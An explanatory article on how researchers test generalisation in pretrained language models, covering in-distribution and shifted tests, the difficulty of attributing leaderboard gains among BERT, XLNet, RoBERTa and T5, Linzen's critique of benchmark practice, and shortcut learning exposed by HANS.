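# Pretrained language models and the testing of generalisation

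## What a test of generalisation measures, and what pretraining adds

A pretrained language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of general text before being given a particular task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 are the best-known early examples, and today's chatbots and coding assistants use the same approach. In machine learning, generalisation means doing well on examples that were not in the training data. For decades researchers have measured it by holding some examples out of training and scoring the system on them. This method requires knowing how the held-out examples relate to everything in the training data, which researchers often do not know when a model has trained on much of the public web.

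### The random split

Suppose a researcher who wants a program to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable collects 10,000 correctly labelled reviews, shuffles them, trains the program on 9,000 and keeps 1,000 for testing it at the end. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) also describes a validation set, a further portion used to choose settings so that those choices do not depend on the test items.

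A program could score perfectly on its training reviews by storing each one with its label, but this wouldn't help with the other thousand, so accuracy there has to come from regularities that hold across reviews. Shuffling the reviews matters as much as holding some back, because it makes both portions samples from one process. Write p(x, y) for the probability that the process behind the training data yields an input x with the right answer y, and q(x, y) for the same probability in the test data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states the standard assumption as p(x, y) = q(x, y), with every example drawn independently. If this holds, accuracy on the test portion is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further reviews from the same source. At 90% correct on 1,000 reviews, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000),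 a little under one percentage point.

This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the same process produced the test items and the training examples. Until recently, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) asked for little more. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that in-distribution scores for automatic parsing on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English, rose from just above 80% at the end of the last century to as much as 96%.

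The random split cannot expose a regularity that holds in the data set but not in the task. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives an example from sentence inference, where a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The people paid to write contradictions often just inserted the word "not", so a system that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears does well in training. It does about equally well on the test portion, because the same workers wrote that too. But it wrongly answers "contradiction" when given "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", although the second sentence follows from the first.

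Reusing the same test set causes a different problem. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that once researchers prefer one method to another because of its test score, the test set has in effect become part of development. They see no clean way to avoid this, since a field needs shared tests to compare methods.

### Tests with a known shift

A shifted test, also called an out-of-distribution test, breaks the equality on purpose: its items differ from the training examples in some known way. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), the difference can lie in which inputs turn up, in which answer is right for a given input, or in both. The common case is covariate shift:

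p(x) ≠ q(x), while p(y | x) = q(y | x).

In a test of generalisation, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a system might be trained on sentence pairs in which "not" occurs mostly in contradictions, then tested on pairs in which it occurs just as often in sentences that follow from the first. A system that had learned the task should lose little accuracy. A large drop is evidence that it had been relying on something else, such as the presence of "not".

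In label shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A system that sees only the phrase cannot be right in both cases, so researchers seldom use label shift as a test. They usually train the system further on the new labels, or turn the problem into covariate shift by adding the missing information to the input ("this is a mascara review"). When the distribution of inputs and the correct answers both change, Hupkes and colleagues call this full shift.

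As Yu and colleagues point out, no system can generalise to test data that bears no resemblance to its training data, and a system that handles one reasonable shift may fail on another. A score on shifted data is therefore meaningful only if it is reported with what shifted and relative to what.

### Pretraining, and the three stages

Pretraining is the first, general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict words in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. BERT learned to predict a missing word from the words around it, and GPT-3 learned to predict the next word from the words before it. The text supplies the right answers, so the corpus can be enormous without anyone having to label it. Researchers can then use the model in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually of one task, and changes the model's weights (the numbers that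 determine its output). Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts the task into the input text, with a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the name "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" to convey something unfinished on which others build. Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, explain that "language model" was too narrow, since the class includes models of images, proteins and other things, and that "pretrained model" seemed to imply that everything important happens after pretraining. They did not mean to abolish the older terms, and thought "pretrained model" apt when discussing adaptation to a task. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls breadth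 of data hard to define precisely and doubts that the definition of a foundation model would work in law. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers have since applied the definition to models with quite different traits and purposes.

For testing, what matters is that there are now two bodies of training data where there used to be one. Hupkes and colleagues write the whole process as three conditional probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, with θ for the weights:

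1. Pretraining: p(θ₁ | pretraining corpus, settings, θ₀)
2. Fine-tuning: p(θ₂ | fine-tuning data, settings, θ₁)
3. Testing: p(answers | test inputs, θ₂)

The first line gives the probability of reaching weights θ₁ from starting weights θ₀, given the corpus and settings such as the learning rate. The second gives the probability of reaching the final weights θ₂ from θ₁, and the third gives the answers that a model with weights θ₂ produces on the test inputs. The first two lines are probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices for a run, and a different seed gives different weights.

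The old procedure, training from scratch, is the case where the pretraining corpus is empty. Prompting uses no fine-tuning data, so it skips the middle stage and θ₂ equals θ₁. Any worked examples in the prompt count as part of the test input. The stage that a shifted test evaluates depends on where in this chain the data changes.

| Where the data differ | What the result bears on |
|---|---|
| Between training and test data, with no pretraining | The training procedure, or one trained model |
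| Between fine-tuning and test data | The fine-tuning procedure, or one fine-tuned model |
| Between pretraining corpus and fine-tuning data, followed by an in-distribution test | Whether pretraining gives weights worth fine-tuning |
| Between pretraining corpus and test data, with no fine-tuning on the task | The pretrained model as it stands |
| At more than one of these points | All the stages together |

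A test can be shifted relative to the fine-tuning data but not relative to the pretraining data. Bommasani and colleagues describe a model for mapping poverty that is pretrained on satellite images from across the world, fine-tuned on labelled images from Nigeria and then tested in Malawi. Malawi is new to the fine-tuning stage, but pretraining may already have included images of it. They also report figures for CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP and a standard image classifier both reach 76% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but CLIP is 35 percentage points ahead on a version made up of sketches. That is a real gain in robustness for anyone who needs sketches recognised, but it could come from either a better way of learning or drawings in the pretraining data.

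The same difficulty is more acute for zero-shot results. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that anyone who starts from a pretrained model also brings in all of its pretraining data, and so can hardly be sure that a task is new to the model. Commercial models add a complication because developers post-train them, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, before release. A tester who only prompts such a model does no training between pretraining and the test, but the developer has already done some, using data the tester did not choose and usually cannot see.

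### What researchers had been testing

Hupkes and colleagues used their scheme to classify the 619 experiments in 449 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP publications. They selected papers with some form of "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract, so they will have missed some work, such as studies of transfer between languages that never use the word. In most of the experiments, the shift was between the test data and the task data used just before testing, which was training data for models built from scratch and fine-tuning data for pretrained ones. Hupkes and colleagues count these two cases together, so their results do not show a majority for fine-tuning alone. Far fewer experiments involved a shift between the pretraining corpus and any later data, although the share with a shift between pretraining and test data had grown over the preceding five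 years.

More troubling, the share of experiments with what the review calls assumed shifts also rose over those five years. In these experiments, researchers say they are testing generalisation, and so assume that the test data differ from the training data, but they neither check the difference nor cite earlier work that establishes it. Most of these shifts were between pretraining and test data. Sometimes the researchers could not have checked. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, includes several designed to measure generalisation, but the developers of the models it first tested had not published their training data. In other cases the researchers had the data but published no extensive analysis of it. Hupkes and colleagues call the trend a move in the wrong direction and attribute it mainly to the growing size of general-purpose corpora.

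An assumed shift may still be real, and many of those test items may well have been new to the models. But if nobody has checked, a high score could come from generalisation or from earlier exposure to the same material, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

### Five causes behind one score

Attribution means saying which cause produced a score, or a difference between two scores. With a pretrained model there are at least five candidates:

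score = f(algorithm, pretraining corpus, fine-tuning data, evaluation set-up, seed)

"Algorithm" covers the design of the network and the method of training it. The evaluation set-up is everything apart from the model that affects the score: the choice of items, the wording of the prompt, the rule for marking answers, the metric, and any tools the model may use. Linzen cites experiments in which BERT's sensitivity to word order varied widely with the seed, which set the starting weights of its final layer and the order of the fine-tuning examples.

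Two systems on a leaderboard often differ in several of the five factors at once. Linzen writes that researchers using such a ranking compare "interactions of architectures, corpus sizes, and computational resources". According to Bommasani and colleagues, a high score on a set of tasks may reflect a strong foundation model or merely a skilful adaptation of it. If each factor had only two settings, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a comparison of two systems would cover two of them.

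A smaller, invented example shows how much this leaves undetermined. The fine-tuning data, evaluation set-up and seed are the same in every run. An old algorithm with a small pretraining corpus scores 60, and a new algorithm with a large corpus scores 80. Nobody has run the old algorithm with the large corpus or the new one with the small corpus. Each row below gives possible scores for these two missing runs, and every row is consistent with the two known scores.

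| Old algorithm, large corpus | New algorithm, small corpus | What would then be true |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | The corpus accounts for the whole gain |
| 60 | 80 | The algorithm accounts for the whole gain |
| 70 | 70 | Each adds 10 points, whatever the other is |
| 62 | 60 | The new algorithm helps only with the large corpus |
| 70 | 50 | The new algorithm is worse with the small corpus and better with the large |

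Mucsányi and colleagues call data "diagonal" when two properties always occur together, as in a set of pictures where every circle is red and every square is blue. Such pictures don't determine whether a system should sort by shape or by colour. A researcher who has only the scores 60 and 80 faces a similar ambiguity. More test items would not resolve it, because they would only make those two scores more precise.

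Running the missing combinations settles the matter in the first three rows, but reveals a further problem in the fourth. Starting from the old system, changing the algorithm first leaves the score at 60, and switching to the large corpus then adds all 20 points. Changing the corpus first adds 2 points, and the algorithm then adds 18. Even with all four scores known, the algorithm's share is 0 or 18 depending on the order of the steps. Averaging the two orders would credit the algorithm with 9 points, but it does not add 9 points with either corpus in the example.

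This is what it means for two causes to interact, and interaction makes it hard to assign each cause a share of the result. The geneticist Richard Lewontin described the problem in a 1974 article about heredity and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by volume. Lewontin was criticising analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing differences among causes, because its results depend on which combinations of causes are common in the sample. In the fourth row, a survey of mostly large-corpus systems would show the algorithm mattering a great deal, while a survey of small-corpus systems would show it not mattering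 at all. The philosopher Northcott later extended the critique, arguing that the method is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

The effect of changing one factor can be measured when the other is specified. In the fourth row, replacing the old algorithm with the new one gains 18 points on the large corpus and nothing on the small one. An ablation study, which changes one component of a system and holds the rest fixed, measures this kind of effect, and its result is valid for the conditions under which the researchers ran it.

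Interactions of this kind occur in real language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained two sorts of network at a range of sizes: the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word after another, and the Transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT-3. To reach a lenient level of error in predicting text, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and to reach a stricter level it needed 29 times as much. The size of the Transformer's advantage thus depends on the scale of the comparison. They also measured a series of improvements one at a time. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computation, but the improvements in combination gave a 7.9-fold saving. The models were small, with at most 29 million weights, and were compared on prediction error rather than task scores,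 so the figures do not carry over directly to a leaderboard. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as established but suggests a different reason for it, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they were working at that scale.

The missing runs are usually missing because they are expensive. Filling in one cell of the invented table means pretraining a superseded algorithm on a huge corpus, with no prospect of a useful product. Linzen proposed a standard pretraining corpus for every system on a leaderboard, which would hold the pretraining data constant. Bommasani and colleagues thought it principled to account for pretraining resources in this way, but expected expense and commercial incentives to keep those resources unequal and controlled comparison difficult.

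## BERT and its successors on the GLUE leaderboards

From 2018 to 2020, researchers often compared pretrained language models by their average scores on two collections of English tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Scores rose quickly, and the developers of the leading models disagreed about why.

### From one network per task to BERT

Before 2018, researchers usually built and trained a separate network for each task, such as classifying film reviews or sentence inference. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) observed that most models that handled more than single words served one task and struggled with unfamiliar kinds of text. Researchers did already reuse word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from a large corpus. ELMo, from 2018, produced vectors that also depend on the rest of the sentence. But both kinds of vector still went into a network designed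 for the task, and researchers usually had to train the rest of that network on the task's own examples. For the first GPT model, also from 2018, OpenAI pretrained a whole Transformer to predict the next word, then fine-tuned all of it.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) kept this plan but changed the pretraining. GPT could use only the words to the left of the one it was predicting, which is a handicap in tasks such as finding the answer to a question within a passage. Using the words on both sides would normally make the prediction trivial, because the network would then have access to the word it was meant to predict. BERT avoids this by hiding some of the words and training the network to predict them from the words on both sides.

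1. Pretraining. A program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% alone. The network learns to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. The mask symbol never appears in later tasks, and using it only 80% of the time reduces the mismatch. In a second exercise, next-sentence prediction, the network learns to judge whether one passage followed another in the source.
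2. Adding an output layer. Every input begins with a special marker, and the network's final vector for that marker, C, serves as a summary of the input. For a task with K possible answers, the probabilities of the answers are softmax(CWᵀ), where W is a new matrix of weights with K rows and softmax turns K numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. In the larger version of BERT, C has 1,024 numbers, so a task with three answers needs 3,072 new weights on top of about 340 million pretrained ones.
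3. Fine-tuning. Training on the task's labelled examples then adjusts all the weights, old and new. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy of the same pretrained model.

Pretraining required a lot of computation, but anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce each published result in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

Devlin and colleagues also ran an ablation that held the corpus, network size and fine-tuning method fixed. On MNLI, a large sentence-inference task, accuracy was 84.4% with both pretraining exercises, 83.9% without next-sentence prediction, and 82.1% without next-sentence prediction and with words predicted only from left to right. On SQuAD, where the system must pick out an answer in a Wikipedia passage, the corresponding scores were 88.5, 87.9 and 77.8. This is good evidence that using both sides of the context helps, especially for finding answers.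 The smaller BERT also averaged 79.6 on eight GLUE tasks against 75.1 for GPT, which was the same size, but BERT had trained on a larger corpus, which may explain part of the difference.

### One score for many tasks

GLUE combines nine existing data sets. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether two questions mean the same thing. The training sets range from 634 examples to about 393,000. Wang and colleagues deliberately included small ones, expecting that models trained separately for each task, without outside knowledge, would eventually be unable to compete.

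The headline score is a plain average. Where a task has two metrics, their mean is the task's score s, and then

GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9.

GLUE's overall score gives its nine tasks equal weight, whatever their size. WNLI, a test of pronoun reference, has 146 test items, so one answer changes the overall score by 100 / (146 × 9), or about 0.08 points.

Within about a year of GLUE's release, the best systems had passed its estimate of human performance. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks, again weighted equally. They discarded candidate tasks on which a BERT-based system did too well, so BERT's low starting score partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

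| System | Year | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline in the GLUE paper, using ELMo | 2018 | 70.0 | |
| GPT | 2018 | 72.8 | |
| BERT | 2018 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 88.4 | |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| People (estimate) | | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Systems from Microsoft and Google passed the estimated human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, and developers of leading models have since moved to other tests.

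In 2019, the best systems already scored higher than people on the GLUE average, but systems still did much worse than people on a set of sentence pairs included with GLUE, which experts had written to test particular points of grammar, logic and knowledge. The best result on these pairs was a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

The leaderboards helped to make "take a pretrained model and fine-tune it" the default. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes GLUE as having become a general marker of progress for the field. On RTE, an inference task with only 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from about 56%, close to chance, to 86.3% in little more than a year. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (October 2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues treated pretraining a Transformer and fine-tuning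 it separately on each task as typical practice. They found that the same network, fine-tuned for the same number of steps, scored 83.3 on GLUE with pretraining and 66.2 without. On English–French translation, where the training set is very large, pretraining made almost no difference, and both scores were about 39.8.

### XLNet, RoBERTa and the source of the gains

Pretraining clearly helped, but it was much harder to say which kind of pretraining was best. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, saw two weaknesses in BERT's objective. The mask symbol is absent from real text, and BERT predicts each hidden word without using the other hidden words. Suppose the program hides "New" and "York" in "New York is a city". BERT's training then maximises

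log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city).

XLNet draws a random order in which to predict the words, and each prediction can use the words that come earlier in that order. If "New" comes before "York", its training maximises

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city).

XLNet keeps the words of a sentence in their normal order but predicts them in many different random orders, so it learns to use context from both sides without mask symbols. Its network also differs from BERT's and is based on Transformer-XL, a design that carries information from one stretch of text to the next.

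XLNet took first place on GLUE, but it had trained on nearly ten times as much text as BERT and processed four times as many sequences. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) therefore returned to BERT's network and masked-word objective in *RoBERTa* and improved the training. They chose new words to mask on every pass, dropped next-sentence prediction, used full-length sequences throughout and processed many more sequences at each step. The table gives their results for large models, with sequence counts calculated from their reported batch sizes and steps.

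| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 256 million | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | about 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | about 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| XLNet | 126 GB | about 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | about 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | about 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |

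The first three rows use the same sources, books and Wikipedia, and the difference between 13 and 16 GB probably comes from how each group cleaned the text.

In these runs, extra text contributed least to RoBERTa's 3.6-point gain over BERT on MNLI, although RoBERTa's success is often attributed to it. Of that gain, 2.4 points came before any text was added, 0.3 came with the extra text and 0.9 with longer training on it. This split depends on the order of the steps, since Liu and colleagues do not report the longest training run on the small corpus. The first 2.4 points also cannot be credited to the improved procedure alone. The text was roughly the same, but RoBERTa processed about three times as many sequences as BERT, which had used shorter sequences for the first 90% of its training.

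The same paper tests XLNet's design more fairly with smaller models, all trained on books and Wikipedia for the same number of steps with the same batch size. On SQuAD 2.0, the original BERT scored 76.3, the best retrained BERT 79.7 and XLNet 81.3. Better training thus removed about two thirds of XLNet's lead over the original BERT. XLNet still led the best retrained BERT by 1.6 points on SQuAD 2.0 and by 1.1 on MNLI, and the two tied on a sentiment task.

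For their own like-for-like comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a large XLNet on BERT's corpus with BERT's settings and compared it with the best of three BERT variants on each task. XLNet scored higher on every task, including MNLI (88.4 to 87.3) and RTE (81.2 to 74.0). The XLNet trained on 126 GB of text beat the original BERT by 3.2 points on MNLI. By this comparison, choosing the best BERT variant accounts for 0.7 of those points, XLNet's design for 1.1, and more text and training for the remaining 1.4.

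XLNet changed the network as well as the objective, so the 1.1-point difference may not be due to the objective alone. In an ablation on small models, putting BERT's objective into the Transformer-XL network raised the SQuAD 2.0 score from 76.3 to 79.6, and switching to XLNet's objective raised it to 81.3. On MNLI the corresponding scores were 84.3, 84.9 and 85.8. The network accounts for most of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 and the objective for most of it on MNLI. No run used XLNet's objective in BERT's original network, so the objective's effect there is unknown.

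In a later version of their paper, Yang and colleagues trained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings on 158 GB of text, nearly as much as RoBERTa's 160 GB but from partly different sources. XLNet scored higher than RoBERTa on MNLI (90.8 to 90.2) and SQuAD 2.0 (90.6 to 89.4), but lower on RTE (85.9 to 86.6). Its design seems to have had a real advantage, but a much smaller one than its first leaderboard result suggested. Liu and colleagues concluded only that BERT's objective remained competitive and that rival methods might also improve with more tuning.

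The leaderboard did not help settle any of this. RoBERTa's 88.5 and XLNet's 88.4 both came from ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models. The 0.1-point gap equals one or two answers on WNLI, where XLNet got two more right than RoBERTa despite its lower overall score.

### T5's one-at-a-time comparisons

Raffel and colleagues tried to separate these factors by changing one thing at a time from a baseline with 220 million weights. They treated every task as producing text from text, so that one network and training procedure could handle them all. The baseline learned to fill in missing words, much as BERT does, from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Ten training runs of the baseline with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.24 on GLUE and 0.42 on SuperGLUE, which is a rough guide to how large a difference chance could produce.

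| Change from the baseline | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| No pretraining | 66.2 | 53.0 |
| Objective: continue a passage | 80.7 | 65.3 |
| Objective: put shuffled words back in order | 73.2 | 58.5 |
| Network: one left-to-right stack | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| Corpus: web pages with little cleaning | 81.5 | 68.0 |
| Corpus: Wikipedia | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| Corpus: Wikipedia and books | 83.7 | 73.2 |
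| Network four times as large | 85.9 | 78.0 |

Filling in missing words clearly beat the other two objectives, while different ways of hiding the words mostly gave similar scores. XLNet's objective was not in the comparison. Raffel and colleagues warn that changing one thing at a time can miss interactions, and their results include one between objective and architecture. In the baseline network, which has one stack of layers for the input and another for the output, filling in missing words scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE and ordinary language modelling 64.3. Language modelling did better in the single left-to-right stack, scoring 56.5 against 55.0 for missing words.

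Pretraining on Wikipedia and books gave a SuperGLUE score 1.9 points higher than pretraining on C4, a far larger corpus. Almost all of the gain came from MultiRC, a reading task, where the share of questions answered entirely correctly rose from 26% to 51%. Much of MultiRC's text comes from fiction, as does much of the book corpus. Pretraining on news similarly raised the score on a reading task built from news articles. A better average on eight tasks could thus come from pretraining text that more closely matches one of them, without the model getting better at learning from text in general.

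The final T5 models combined the best choices with far more training. At the baseline's size, about 30 times as much pretraining raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 73.9, and adding the improvements in method raised it to 75.6. Size made a larger difference. On the official test set, the final model with 220 million weights scored 76.2 and the one with 11 billion scored 88.9. The developers also mixed labelled tasks into the pretraining corpus, so both models were pretrained partly on the benchmarks' own training examples.

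### Linzen's objection

Linzen argued in 2020 that the whole contest was measuring the wrong thing, at least for anyone who wants machines to learn language as people do. He called the method "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" evaluation, or PAID. The argument has five premises:

1. The leaderboards rank systems by accuracy and take no account of how much text each one trained on.
2. The amounts differ enormously. Linzen estimated 3.3 billion words for BERT, about 13 billion for XLNet, 28 billion for RoBERTa and 130 billion for T5.
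3. A person meets fewer than 100 million words before adulthood.
4. A model that learns well from little text is therefore at a disadvantage, and researchers have a reason to pursue designs that can absorb ever more of it.
5. The tests are in-distribution, so a model can gain by learning patterns peculiar to the fine-tuning data.

He concluded that a rising score need not mean progress towards a system that generalises as people do.

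The first premise is plainly right, since SuperGLUE's rules let developers use almost any public or private data. The second premise's estimate for XLNet is probably too low, though correcting it doesn't undermine the argument. Linzen assumed 78 GB of text, but Liu and colleagues list 126 GB, which would be about 22 billion words at his conversion rate.

The fourth premise is less secure. Linzen suggested that large Transformers might work well only with far more text than a person ever encounters. Raffel and colleagues had already pretrained their baseline on smaller portions of C4, repeating the text to keep the amount of training constant. With 134 million tokens, roughly as much as a person encounters, the model's score fell by only 0.7 points on GLUE and 1.4 on SuperGLUE. With 34 million, it fell by 3.7 and 6.6. The 134 million tokens were therefore enough for most of the benefit of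 pretraining, though the model was trained on them 256 times and then on the tasks' own training sets. The 11-billion-parameter model might have lost more, since larger models memorise a small corpus more easily.

GLUE contains a mild shift between training and test data. Part of the MNLI test uses genres that are missing from its training set, and BERT scored 85.9 on that part, compared with 86.7 on the genres it was trained on. But the people who wrote the sentence pairs may have kept the same habits across genres, such as putting "not" into contradictions. BERT did much worse on tests designed to break such patterns, such as HANS.

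T5 scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE against 89.8 for people, but this comparison is hard to interpret. As Linzen points out, models may receive hundreds of thousands of examples of a task before the test, whereas people rely on their general command of the language. The similar averages also combine very different results on individual tasks. T5 answered 63% of MultiRC questions entirely correctly against 52% for people, but scored about 94% on the Winograd pronoun task, where people got everything right.

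Linzen wanted new leaderboards alongside the existing ones. Models would be pretrained on a standard corpus, with separate rankings for those trained on smaller and smaller portions of it, some below 100 million words. Developers would test the models on sets designed by experts, without fine-tuning on them. The BabyLM challenge later adopted the idea of a small, fixed corpus.

He also conceded that an engineer who wants to plug a finished model into a larger system may need only the combined result, whatever produced it. This is a fair defence of the leaderboards, but only when the engineer's task resembles the tests and the available model is the one that earned the score. SuperGLUE excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes, and the MultiRC result shows how far a ranking can depend on the match between corpus and task. RoBERTa's GLUE entry combined between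 five and seven models for each task, which few engineers would want to run. The defence also doesn't help a laboratory choose between a new pretraining objective, more text, longer training and a larger network, because a combined score doesn't show which of these is worth paying for.

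## Sentence-inference models on shifted tests

GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly test models on examples that people produced in the same way as the training data. Researchers built shifted tests, many of them for sentence inference, to find out whether models had learned more than the patterns in one data set. BERT did very badly on one of these tests in 2019. Later models did much better, but it has been hard to tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining, partly because scores on shifted tests vary so much by chance.

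### Sentence pairs and their accidental cues

Researchers usually call sentence inference "natural language inference", and the two sentences the premise and the hypothesis. There are three possible labels, as in these pairs from MNLI:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment (it follows) |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
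| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The two standard training sets are SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions, and MNLI, with about 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses for both, and their habits left cues such as a link between the word "not" and the label "contradiction". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, cite two earlier studies in which systems given only the hypothesis did far better than chance, even though the correct label depends on the premise.

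### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were also using cues in sentence structure. They described three shortcuts, each after the first a special case of the one above it in the table. They then counted the MNLI training examples that supported and contradicted each one.

| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | A pair where this fails | Examples for | Examples against |
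|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut may do little to prevent a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could keep the shortcut and add a separate rule about negation.

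HANS, the test that McCoy and colleagues built, has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but it follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. A model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment" every time, scoring 100% on one half and 0% on the other. "Contradiction" and "neutral" are treated as a single answer, so guessing would score 50%. To keep the test fair, McCoy and colleagues used only plausible sentences, and only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions the test needs. HANS is a case of covariate shift because its sentences are unusual but the rule for the right answer is the same.

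The smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the shortcuts give the right answer. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken strings and 16% for grammatical units. Its average over the six parts was about 55%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well whether the shortcuts gave the right or wrong answer.

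The fine-tuning data seems to explain much of the failure. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. Some of this improvement probably came from memorising templates. When they left certain templates out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", apparently because every passive sentence in the added data was in a pair labelled "non-entailment". But the extra training also raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% on short, non-entailed comparisons from another data set with a different vocabulary. BERT's network could evidently handle such sentences, but MNLI provided little training signal for doing so.

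Three older models without BERT's pretraining scored 1% or 2% on examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, while BERT scored 16%. McCoy and colleagues could not say whether BERT's small advantage came from its network or from the much larger amount of text it had trained on.

### What pretraining adds

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared older models with BERT and its successors on seven data sets. They trained each model on one kind of text and tested it on another. The table gives some of their scores, first on familiar text and then on shifted text. The convolutional networks, which read a text in short windows, and the LSTMs both used word2vec, a set of pretrained word vectors.

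| Trained on, then tested on | LSTM | Convolutional network | BERT (smaller) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long amateur film reviews, short expert ones | 89.9, 63.7 | 91.0, 83.0 | 91.8, 87.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |
| Similarity of headlines, of other news sentences | 66.2, −1.9 | 67.4, 9.8 | 87.0, 69.9 | 91.3, 75.5 |
| Reviews of American restaurants, of Chinese ones | 88.0, 87.2 | 89.6, 88.6 | 90.8, 91.0 | 93.0, 90.8 |

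The film and restaurant figures are percentages of correct answers, and the similarity figures are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. On film reviews, BERT and the convolutional network were within a point of each other on familiar text, but the convolutional network lost 8.0 points on the shifted text, while BERT lost only 4.3. Higher accuracy on familiar text therefore does not explain BERT's advantage. On restaurant reviews, the shift made little difference to any of the four models.

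For sentence inference, Hendrycks and colleagues report results only for pretrained models. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI's telephone transcripts scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. A change of genre did little harm, as on the official MNLI test. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found that pretrained Transformers were less robust than older models on noisy data.

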